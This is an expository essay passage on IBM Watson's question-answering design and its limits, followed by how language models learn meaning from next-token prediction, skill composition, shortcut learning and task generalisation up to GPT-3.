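| Geography | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Matching passages | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
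| Reliability of sources | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Argentina's weighted scores add up to 0.6 + 2.7 + 1.6 + 0.7 = 5.6, so *E* is 1.1 and the confidence is 75 per cent. Bolivia's add up to 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.5, so *E* is −2.0 and the confidence is 12 per cent. Bolivia scores higher on popularity, but popularity has a low weight.

Watson learned its weights from old clues. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that the training set had about 25,000 clues with known answers. These produced 5.7 million clue-candidate pairs, each with 550 scores or other features. Training found the weights that best separated the right candidates from the wrong ones. The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other techniques, but logistic regression, the technique described here, consistently worked better.

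Adding to this design is less risky than adding to the earlier parsers, in which a new word could cause new misreadings. If someone adds a useless scorer to DeepQA, training can give it a weight near zero, which leaves the rest of the system largely unaffected. Watson could also pursue several readings of a clue and choose among them later using the evidence, so an ambiguity took more computing time but did not necessarily cause an error.

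Watson also used its confidence in an answer to decide whether to attempt the clue. Suppose two systems each find the right answer to 40 per cent of clues. If the first system's confidence scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, and it attempts only the half of the clues on which it is most confident, it gets 80 per cent of those correct. If the second system's scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, it gets 40 per cent correct on average, however few it attempts. The team therefore measured precision, the percentage of attempted clues that Watson got right, together with the percentage it attempted.

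### The climb to the 2011 match

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems in TREC, an annual evaluation. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. It did badly, even on the few clues where its confidence was highest.

| System | Share of clues attempted | Precision |
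|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, December 2006 | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, December 2006 | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

For comparison, winning human contestants typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues in a game and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. In his run of 74 straight wins, Jennings answered 62 per cent and got 92 per cent of those right. The share of clues people answer is limited partly because they must beat their opponents to the buzzer.

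In the televised match, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The table summarises tests on thousands of clues that the developers had not seen. These tests are better evidence of Watson's ability than the match, whose result also depended on betting, luck and Watson's great speed on the buzzer.

Watson is an unusually clear example of a narrow system improving by small steps. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years and checked how each new component affected the whole system. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) reports that several of Watson's strategies came from earlier research by Boris Katz, who had begun building a question-answering system in the early 1980s.

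But improvements began to accumulate only after the team replaced nearly all of its original, conventional system, including the basic design. It had first spent many months adding published techniques to that system, with little effect. Some of the later gains also had little to do with meaning. Gondek and colleagues found that a better way of filling in missing scores raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. A group of other improvements, including separate treatment for different types of clue and merging answers such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", together added 1.6 points.

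Ferrucci (2013) wrote in NASA's magazine *ASK* that the improvements also got "smaller and smaller because the problems remaining were the hardest ones". One example was a clue about a man who, on hearing of the discovery of George Mallory's body, said he still thought he was first. The answer is Edmund Hillary, but the clue doesn't mention Mount Everest, so the program has to work out that it is about climbing the mountain. Watson also did worse on clues written after 2002, when the show made them quirkier and funnier, and the team had to do more work to recover the performance lost to this slight change in style.

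### Toronto

The final clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Both human players correctly answered Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "Toronto", followed by a row of question marks.

Ferrucci explained the mistake in a question-and-answer session for PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011). Watson had given Toronto a confidence of 14 per cent and Chicago 11 per cent. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with confidence that low, but every player has to answer the final one. Watson had learned from past games that the category is a poor guide to the kind of answer wanted. For example, the answer to an earlier "U.S. Cities" clue about Rochester, New York, was the Erie Canal, which the city grew up beside. Watson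 therefore gave the category little weight, and it found more evidence linking Toronto to the war, because of the city's Lester Pearson airport. When the clue was reworded to begin "This U.S. City", Watson ranked Chicago first.

So Watson had the geographical knowledge it needed but did not apply it strictly enough. The original clue begins "Its largest airport" without saying what "its" refers to. A human player sees that it must mean a city in the category, which rules out Toronto completely. In the Rochester clue, the category only gives the topic. The category should therefore be decisive in the original clue and count for almost nothing in the Rochester clue, but a weighted sum tends to give it a similar weight in both. Watson did have separate weights for some broad classes of clue, but these were evidently not enough here.

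SHRDLU could treat context as decisive because it had a complete record of its small world. Watson had to learn from examples how much weight to give each kind of context, and the weights it learned were right on average but wrong for this clue. About 12 per cent of clues do not name the kind of answer wanted, so Watson often had to infer it from context.

Other errors in the match followed a similar pattern. A critical review in *The New Atlantis* lists Watson's failure on a joke about naming Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain whose name people avoid, and its answer "Dorothy Parker" where the right one was *The Elements of Style*. The reviewer concluded that Watson could not process language with much sophistication. That seems fair for jokes and clues without helpful keywords, but the pardon clue shows that some of its processing went well beyond matching keywords.

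### The dispute over what Watson had achieved

The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw the victory as progress towards machines that understand language. Ben Goertzel, a founder of the OpenCog project, thought the disagreement was about more than Watson. Some people expect general intelligence to come from steadily improving narrow systems, while others, including Goertzel, think it differs in kind from them.

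Watson offers some support to the first group, and to the LessWrong developer who thought only assembly was missing. DeepQA combined more than 100 techniques, few of them new, and together they did far better than any had done alone. Ferrucci said in Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact* that the breakthrough lay in "how we pulled everything together". But the parts all served one task, and combining them produced a much better question-answering system. Watson still could not learn a different game from a description of the rules.

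Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI researchers for the first-step fallacy, responded in the *New York Times* with the philosopher Sean Kelly. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) accepted that Dreyfus's old arguments against hand-written rules did not apply to a system that learned from data, and they found Watson's handling of puns and ambiguity impressive. Their new argument was about Toronto and had two steps.

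Kelly and Dreyfus first argue that Watson has no sense of relevance. A person sees at once that the mismatch with "U.S. Cities" is harmless for the Erie Canal and fatal for Toronto, whereas Watson can use only how often such mismatches have occurred in the past. They conclude that "past frequency is simply no guide to relevance". This describes Watson's mistake well, but the conclusion is too strong. A system could count how often the category supplies the answer type when the clue contains only a pronoun, and that frequency would be a good guide. The Toronto error shows that Watson's statistics were too coarse, but it doesn't show that statistics can never capture relevance.

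The second step is the claim that things are relevant to people because things matter to them. Nothing matters to a computer, so on this account it cannot judge relevance outside a game in which its builders have fixed what counts as winning. The Toronto answer does little to support this. A contestant who did not care about the game would still know that Toronto is not in the United States. Kelly and Dreyfus could reply that even this contestant has a lifetime of caring about other things, and has learned from it what to notice. That may be how people acquire a sense of relevance, but it gives no reason why a machine could not acquire one in another way.

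The computer scientist Lillian Lee said that critics could not dismiss Watson as brute force, as some had dismissed Deep Blue, because it had to learn how to weigh many different kinds of response. Ferrucci was more cautious and said that the team had "only scratched the surface" of language understanding. He thought that extending the approach beyond one domain would require a feedback loop in which a system extracts basic grammar and meaning from text, learns from the context, and asks people for whatever it cannot find by reading. This is a fuller version of the loop that the LessWrong commenter hoped for, and it resembles Lenat's plan for Cyc, except that reading comes first.

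By 2017 Ferrucci had left IBM and founded a research group, Elemental Cognition. He told Lorica (2017), in *Language understanding remains one of AI's grand challenges*, that Watson "did not actually try to build an understanding". It had learned which phrases might mean the same thing from the way words occur together. The new group's system was supposed to build a model of how the world works, use it to explain why somebody would say those words, and improve it by asking human experts questions. Ferrucci had a new venture to promote, but his description of Watson fits what the team had published in 2010. His description is stronger evidence of what the designers attempted than of what such methods can achieve. Murdock and Tesauro, who had also worked on Watson, thought similar data-driven methods might let computers outperform people on virtually any factual question within a decade. Language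 models have since taken such methods much further.

Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) complained in *Explaining Watson* that nobody could say *why* Watson worked, although IBM had published a great deal about how it worked. Watson largely abandoned the usual approach, in which a program builds up the meaning of a sentence from its grammar, yet it used nearly all the tools linguists had developed for that approach. Four years after the match, the three researchers knew of no other group that had reproduced Watson's results. They wanted a formal semantics for Watson, meaning a mathematical account of what its scores represent and why combining them leads to right answers.

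Zadrozny and colleagues give the example question "Which 19th century US presidents were assassinated?" A program is unlikely to find a ready-made list of nineteenth-century presidents, so Watson would first collect candidates and then look for evidence that each one fitted the description. The researchers asked whether this method was a fundamental advance, which should work for other subjects, or a lucky trick that may not.

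### From quiz questions to medicine

IBM had already tested how well DeepQA transferred to the TREC evaluation, whose factual questions are worded more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. In mid-2008, with no adaptation, DeepQA answered about 35 per cent of the questions correctly. The team then spent a few weeks adding components from two older systems designed for TREC and retrained the weights on TREC questions. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent, while neither of the older systems had reached 50. In 2010 the team repeated the experiment and got 51 per cent without adaptation and 67 per cent with it.

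The rise from 35 to 51 per cent is the best evidence for transfer, because it came before any adaptation to TREC. Two years of work aimed mainly at *Jeopardy!* had also improved the answers to TREC's questions. Nothing like this happened with LUNAR. But *Jeopardy!* and TREC were similar tasks, since both ask for a short fact that somebody has usually written down.

Medicine looked like a natural next step, because doctors also have to weigh uncertain evidence for several possible answers. Ferrucci's slides describe a first test that tried the *Jeopardy!* system, unchanged, on 188 diagnosis questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz run by the American College of Physicians. One question was to name the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. The longer-term plan was for Watson to read a patient's entire medical record, suggest several diagnoses with the evidence for each, and ask for details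 that would help it choose between them.

A patient's record lacks much of what DeepQA relied on. No sentence in it names the kind of answer wanted. The answer may depend on combining a test result, an old prescription and a remark in a doctor's notes. Zadrozny and colleagues had asked what Watson would do if no single document held the answer. They also doubted that using document titles as candidates would work for every type of question, although it suited *Jeopardy!*, where many answers have their own encyclopedia entries. Watson's developers also had about 200,000 old clues with agreed answers. In medicine, experts may disagree about the best treatment, and the right answer can change when new research appears.

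The best-known medical project was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer treatment and shelved it before it entered clinical use. In 2022 IBM sold the main data and analytics business of Watson Health, its medical division. These failures do not show how much the technology was to blame. The university's auditors criticised MD Anderson's management of the project but gave no opinion on whether the program worked, and IBM used the Watson name for many products that had little in common with the quiz player.

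IBM's medical work did not repeat DeepQA's quick success with TREC, another set of short factual questions. IBM could reuse the general design of generating candidates, scoring them and learning the weights, but it needed new sources, scorers and training examples for medicine, and had to deal with a kind of problem that was not posed as a question. DeepQA's success with TREC was a poor guide to how it would do in a hospital.

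## Learning meaning by predicting text

LUNAR's builders wrote its semantics by hand, while Watson's builders wrote its scorers and used training to set the weights. Nobody writes semantics for a language model. Its developers collect a vast amount of text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It learns meaning only to the extent that meaning helps it predict.

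### The training objective

At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | preceding tokens)

The sum covers every position, and "log" is the natural logarithm. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. After each batch of text, the training program slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss.

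In the passage "Rosa flew from Madrid to Lima. She had no change for the bus there, so a stranger gave her two ___", the next word is "soles". To predict it confidently, a model needs the right sense of "change" (coins, not an alteration), the right referent for "there" (Lima, not Madrid) and the fact that Peruvians pay in soles. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the model gets wrong | Probability of "soles" | Loss |
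|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Cannot tell whether "there" is Lima or Madrid | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Does not know Peru's currency | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Does not take "change" to mean coins | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Nobody has to label the sense of "change" or enter Peru's currency in a table, because each gap in the model's knowledge raises the loss. But a model could guess "soles" just because the word often appears near "Lima". That shortcut fails on "Rosa flew from Lima to Madrid", where the stranger hands over euros. Training discourages the shortcut only to the extent that the text contains such sentences.

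Even a perfect model would have some loss, since people can continue most sentences in several ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, therefore separate this unavoidable part from the excess loss, which reflects the model's own mistakes. They use a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to the company's Chinchilla experiments, for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

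loss per token = 1.61 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, an excess of 0.25. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens lowers the total by just 7 per cent, to 1.73, but halves the excess. This helps explain how a tiny improvement in prediction can come with a large improvement in what a model can do.

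### One word, different vectors

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in a text about rivers as in one about money. Most current models then adjust it using attention, a mechanism central to the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

A transformer has many layers. In each one, the model computes three more vectors from every token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it compares the query for "bank" with the key of each token so far, which gives each token a score. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

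share of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

Finally, it multiplies each token's value by that token's share and adds the results to the vector for "bank".

Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, one for water and one for money, and that "bank" starts at (1, 1). In "The river burst its bank", let "river" have a score of 2.2 and the other four words a score of 0. Since e^2.2 ≈ 9.0 and e^0 = 1, the share of "river" is 9.0 / (9.0 + 4) = 0.69. If its value is (2, 0) and the other words contribute nothing, "bank" moves to (2.4, 1). In "The robber fled the bank", the same score for "robber" and a value of (0, 2) would move "bank" to (1, 2.4). Real vectors often have thousands of numbers, few of which are so easy to interpret. Models that write text from left to right use only earlier tokens, so in "the bank of the river" the vector for "bank" cannot include information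 from "river", and the vectors of later words have to reflect the right sense.

Watson's fixed weights led to its Toronto mistake. Attention instead computes new weights for each text, so the same phrase can decide the result in one sentence and have almost no effect in another.

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, looked for this process using ambiguous words they invented. They replaced half the occurrences of "structure" and "marmalade" in a collection of recipes with "structalade", did the same with 49 other unlikely pairs, and trained small models on the result. They compared a model's internal vectors for "This is another structalade, like the other one" with those for a version ending in "marmalade". In the middle layers, the word "marmalade" moved the vectors towards those for a sentence purely about marmalade. The mere presence of the word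 may explain some of that movement, but when they merged two similar words, "mango" and "papaya", into "papango", adding "mango" to the sentence changed almost nothing.

### Skills in order of usefulness

The loss falls smoothly as models grow, which is odd if a model improves by learning separate things such as the currency of Peru. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns them in order, starting with those that reduce the loss most. The skill in position *k* helps with a share of predictions proportional to *k*^−(*a*+1), where *a* is a positive constant, so most skills are useful far less often than the first few.

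If lacking a skill costs the same each time the model needs it, the excess loss after *n* skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

excess loss ∝ Σ *k*^−(*a*+1), for all *k* greater than *n* ≈ *n*^−*a* / *a*

If *a* = 1, the frequencies fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first skill helps with 61 per cent of predictions and the tenth with 0.6 per cent. A model with ten skills lacks the one it needs for 5.8 per cent of predictions, and a model with a hundred skills for 0.6 per cent, so having ten times as many skills cuts the excess loss to about a tenth. Each new skill brings a sudden gain on the predictions that need it, but most skills are so rare that learning one hardly changes the average loss, so the overall curve looks smooth.

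For language, the returns diminish much faster. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the loss of Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. At that rate, ten times as many skills would remove only 17 per cent of the excess loss, and halving it would take more than 4,000 times as many. The Chinchilla formula's exponent for model size, 0.34, implies that halving it would take slightly under eight times as many. The estimates differ so much partly because the Chinchilla formula first subtracts the loss that no model can avoid.

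To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed the power law. In each subtask, the network received 100 binary digits and had to work out whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd. The networks learned common subtasks before rare ones, usually quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers had built the assumed structure into the data, so the result shows that the explanation can work, but not that it describes language.

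To test the theory on language, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model, putting together those that depended on similar parameters. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory implied that the sizes of the groups should fall with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is consistent with the theory, but the uncertainty is large enough that it is also consistent with quite different theories. Most individual predictions improved gradually over several model sizes. The researchers attributed this to several skills contributing to one prediction, but acknowledged that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout.

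If the quantization model is right, a larger model has the skills of a smaller one and some others, which gives the accumulation premise a precise form. Developers usually train the larger model from scratch, so it has to relearn the old skills, but nobody has to design them again. The theory doesn't support the transfer premise, because it treats skills as independent, so learning one doesn't help with the next. It also implies that a model will learn a skill very late if the skill rarely helps to predict text, however important it is in life. This is a problem for the view that general intelligence will follow from prediction alone.

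Later work has used parts of the theory and disputed others. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a formula for how model size and a limited supply of text jointly affect the loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a more general theory, which suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, not one by one. Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains much of the smooth decline in loss without separate skills. In this account, a wider model has more room to keep its features from interfering with one another, and a deeper one averages out more of its errors. So a smooth curve is poor evidence for any one of these theories.

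### Combining skills

Answering a question usually takes several skills at once, and the possible combinations quickly outnumber all the sentences people have written. With 10,000 skills, there are about 10³² ordered ways to choose eight. If a model had to see each combination in training, it could learn only a tiny fraction of them.

Arora and Goyal argue that a model with low error on a text as a whole must be reasonably competent at most of the skills needed to understand it. They treat the text as a large number of short pieces, each of which takes a random set of skills to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood a piece, and a mistake counts against every skill the piece needed. Because the skills are mixed at random, a small number of misunderstood pieces cannot cause many failures in most of the skills.

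The original argument also extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of pieces. If the pieces are joined in pairs, up to 20 per cent of the pairs contain a mistake. A larger model with half the excess loss makes mistakes on 5 per cent of pieces, and therefore on at most 10 per cent of pairs. Pairs of skills can then replace single skills in the original argument, so the larger model is guaranteed to handle most pairs at least as well as the smaller one handled most single skills. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times the scale. A hundred times the scale gives the same guarantee for sets of four skills, and a thousand times for sets of eight.

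In Arora and Goyal's illustration, a model is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most sets of eight skills, although its training text could contain only a tiny fraction of the 10³² possible combinations. The mathematics is rigorous, but it takes the formula for the loss as given and assumes that the test questions closely track the loss. It also doesn't explain how a network combines skills. The guarantee covers only text like the training text, so it doesn't extend to kinds of situations that nobody writes about.

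*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real models could combine skills, using a list of 101 language skills and 100 unusual topics. A typical task was to write at most two sentences about sewing that included a metaphor, a red herring and a simple logical deduction. The model had three attempts at each task, and the table gives the share of tasks on which at least one attempt got full marks. The strict version left out the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

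| Skills to combine | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

GPT-4 did more than repeat combinations it had read. Using a public collection of web text, Yu and colleagues estimated that a training text would contain at most 7 per cent of the combinations of five skills and a topic. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent in the strict version, so at least a third of its successes must have been new combinations. For six skills, they estimated 0.1 per cent, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8 per cent. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, and the calculation assumes that skills occur independently of one another, but the gap for six skills is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong. GPT-4 also graded the answers,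 including its own. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that human graders disagreed with one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's.

These results support the idea that models can combine familiar skills in new ways, and that larger models of the same family can combine more. They do not test the prediction that the number of skills doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. They also date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) followed up by training smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four and five skills, and at combining skills left out of the training. This is a fairly clear case of transfer, though only between similar writing exercises.

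The order in which models learn gives further evidence. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models at successive points in training on 53 simple tasks and 38 that chained simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. Models from four families learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic near the end. The orders were similar when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed accuracy, but much less similar when they measured each model against its own best score.

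In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task was learned no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it was learned before one of them, and in three before both. This mostly fits the idea that complex abilities build on simple ones, and is evidence against treating skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites work showing that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If that is common, it weakens the case for building narrow systems first and widening them later, since a system trained only on a narrow task may lack the prerequisites for learning it well.

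### Gains that were shortcuts

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains questions about short passages, and every answer is a phrase from the passage. By 2017 many systems did well on it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage. One system had correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback played in a certain Super Bowl at age 38. It switched to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence giving someone of that name a jersey number in an invented "Champ Bowl".

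When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD passages, the average score across 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 per cent. For four of the systems, the average fell to 7 per cent when the added words did not have to form a grammatical sentence. The systems had evidently learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words that resembled the question. This usually works on SQuAD, where most passages contain only one good candidate. Training on altered passages helped against the same kind of alteration, but much less when the misleading sentence came at the beginning.

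In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found a similar problem in systems that judge whether one sentence implies another. In the usual training examples, when every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the first nearly always implies the second. They built a test called HANS in which this pattern fails half the time. For example, "The judge was thanked by the actor" does not imply "The judge thanked the actor". BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored about 84 per cent on the standard test. On the HANS examples where the pattern gives the wrong answer, BERT and three other systems mostly scored below 10 per cent, while guessing would have scored 50.

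BERT had learned from a great deal of text before its training on inference, so it may well have picked up the grammar it needed but not used it. A later experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) suggests this. They trained 100 copies of BERT on the same inference examples, varying only the random elements of the training. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their scores on sentences that swapped subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. The standard test therefore could not distinguish a copy that had learned something about grammar from one that had only learned to count shared words.

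Better pretrained models relied less on this rule. Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that such models did better on HANS because they could generalise from the few counterexamples in the ordinary training data, as one would hope if learning from text builds real semantic ability. But in 2023 McKenna and colleagues found a new shortcut. Several large language models tended to accept an inference if its conclusion was a familiar statement, regardless of the first sentence.

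Irrelevant sentences also continued to mislead models on harder problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 per cent for the weakest models, but by less than 20 per cent for OpenAI's o1-preview, which had extra training in reasoning. Models have improved greatly since then. This history suggests that models rely less on shortcuts as they improve and as their data contain more counterexamples, and that a new test is often needed to find the shortcuts that remain.

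### Two studies of ambiguity in training

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether ambiguity makes language harder for a model to learn. This question bears directly on the objection that wider coverage brings more possible readings.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (August 2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, found that language models have more difficulty learning ambiguous contexts, where many different tokens could come next. For example, "The cat sat on the" is ambiguous because "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable continuations. In their simplified model, storing a context with *k* equally likely continuations takes about *k* times as much capacity as storing one with a single continuation. Ambiguous contexts also take longer to learn because each continuation appears less often.

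To check this, they trained a small transformer on text in which each word depended only on the two before it, so that they knew the correct probabilities. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model's predictions got worse as the number of likely continuations grew. It systematically gave some probability to words that should never have come next. The model therefore needed more examples of a more ambiguous context to reach the same accuracy. Longer vectors helped mainly with the ambiguous contexts.

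Nobody knows the correct probabilities for ordinary text, so the researchers treated those from a language model with 13 billion parameters as correct and compared a model with 1 billion against them. The pattern was similar but less clean. Zucchet and colleagues think real language is easier to learn than their theory implies, because a model can learn a rare context from more common ones that resemble it.

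A month later, Regneri and colleagues reported that ambiguity generally does no harm. They trained small models on recipes and simple children's stories with up to 50 invented words, such as "structalade" and "papango". When these completely replaced the original words, the models predicted the next token more accurately overall. The change closely followed the drop in the number of different tokens relative to text length. When the invented words replaced the originals only half the time, so that both stayed in use like synonyms in real language, accuracy did not change significantly.

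Their more detailed results are less favourable. Accuracy was significantly lower on stretches of text that contained a word with two unrelated meanings, such as "structalade", than on other text. Broad words like "papango" caused no such drop. Ambiguity lowered accuracy in only a small part of the text, so the overall average did not show the effect.

The studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Zucchet and colleagues count how many tokens can follow a context, and note that they use "ambiguity" more broadly than linguists do. Regneri and colleagues count how many meanings a word has. Many tokens can follow a context that contains no ambiguous words, and a word with several meanings can still be easy to predict, as "banks" is after "The river burst its".

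The August theory could explain much of the September result. In a recipe, "add one diced" might be followed by "mango" or "papaya". Once "papango" has replaced both, the model has one continuation to learn instead of two, so its task gets easier. After "structalade", however, the text may continue as it would after either "structure" or "marmalade". Unless the model has used the earlier context to choose between them, it faces more possible continuations than before, and its task gets harder. The two studies also score models differently. Regneri and colleagues check whether the model's top choice is right, which it can be even if the model gives some probability to impossible words.

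The September result mildly supports the view that a system which learns from text gains clues for telling meanings apart as fast as it gains new meanings. But Regneri and colleagues deliberately paired the least similar words they could find. "Structures" and "marmalade" rarely appear in the same kind of sentence, so almost any neighbouring word shows which one is meant. Washington the city and Washington the government appear in much more similar sentences, so a model has fewer clues for telling them apart.

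## From answering questions to doing general tasks

Predicting text gives a language model semantic abilities on many subjects, but general intelligence also includes translating, planning, proving theorems and running a business. Researchers found that people can phrase almost any task as a question, so one question-answering program can accept them all. They later extended such programs with training and software that have little to do with reading, which makes it harder to tell how much of their ability comes from semantics.

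### Any task as a question

Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook observed in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) that almost any task can be phrased as a question and an answer. "Translate this letter into German" becomes "What is this letter in German?" They used this form to divide language understanding into 20 small tests, the bAbI tasks. A simulated world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects, generated short stories such as "John is in the playground. John picked up the football." The question "Where is the football?" then tested whether a program could combine two facts. Other tasks involved counting, pronouns or finding a route between rooms.

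Weston and colleagues' best program averaged 93 per cent when they trained a separate copy on each task, and 92 per cent when one copy learned all 20. One program could therefore hold many skills with almost no loss of accuracy, which mildly supports the idea that skills can accumulate. It is not evidence of transfer, because training on the other 19 tasks did not raise the average, and the researchers left transfer to later work. The training data also marked the sentences that mattered for each question, which ordinary text does not do. Even with this help, the program answered only 36 per cent of the route-finding questions correctly, and ten times as many examples did not bring it up to the pass mark. The researchers thought this task needed a general search procedure, which their program lacked.

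"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" claimed that a program which failed any one of its 20 tests would probably also fail at real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. Despite its title, it did not claim that a program which passed all 20 would be close to general intelligence. Treating success as a minimum requirement is a safer use of toy problems than the first-step reasoning Dreyfus attacked.

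In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) used ten existing collections of language problems, together called decaNLP, instead of toy stories. They turned every example into a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" and the context was the English sentence. For film reviews, the question was whether the review was positive or negative. Designers of earlier programs had usually built the choice of task into the network. Here only the wording of the question indicated the task, so a user could switch tasks by rewording it. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry" in the film review question, accuracy fell only slightly.

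One of the ten tasks was to find a stated relation in a passage, such as who illustrated a certain book. The test used kinds of relation that were not in the training examples. A network trained on all ten tasks scored 11 points higher than the best network trained on this task alone. But training on all ten lowered the standard translation score from 25.5 to 16.1, so learning tasks together could help some and hurt others. People also still had to collect examples for every task, which nobody could do for everything a person might want.

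### Tasks that ordinary text contains

Radford, Wu and colleagues suggested in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that much of this collecting was unnecessary, because web pages already contain tasks with their solutions. One page quotes a French sentence and gives the English in brackets, and another lists questions with their answers. To predict the next word at those points, a model has to translate the sentence or answer the question.

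A program for one task estimates P(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A general program has to estimate P(output | input, task). In a language model, the input and the task description are both earlier text, so predicting the text that follows already covers the general case, at least in principle.

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by building GPT-2, a model trained on about eight million web pages. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article, since people often write this abbreviation before a summary. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 did better on CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. It scored 55 on a scale that measures word overlap with the correct answers, where people score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four older systems it was compared with,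 although they had trained on more than 127,000 CoQA examples and it had trained on none. Some of its success came from shortcuts like those on SQuAD, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage.

GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 81.5 on the same test, again without CoQA examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) also showed that a user could teach GPT-3 a task by putting a few solved examples before the new problem. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. BBN's customers had to define a new vocabulary for each subject, and IBM had to retrain Watson's weights, but a user of GPT-3 could switch tasks by typing a paragraph. GPT-3 was often wrong, but it was not narrow in the sense of needing new engineering for each domain.

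Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training text. If it only recognises tasks, the range of tasks it can do reflects how much text it was trained on, and gives the transfer premise little support. Brown and colleagues therefore tried tasks that the web was unlikely to contain, such as using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition once. GPT-3 showed some skill at these, so recognising whole tasks can't fully explain its performance.

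### Practice in following instructions

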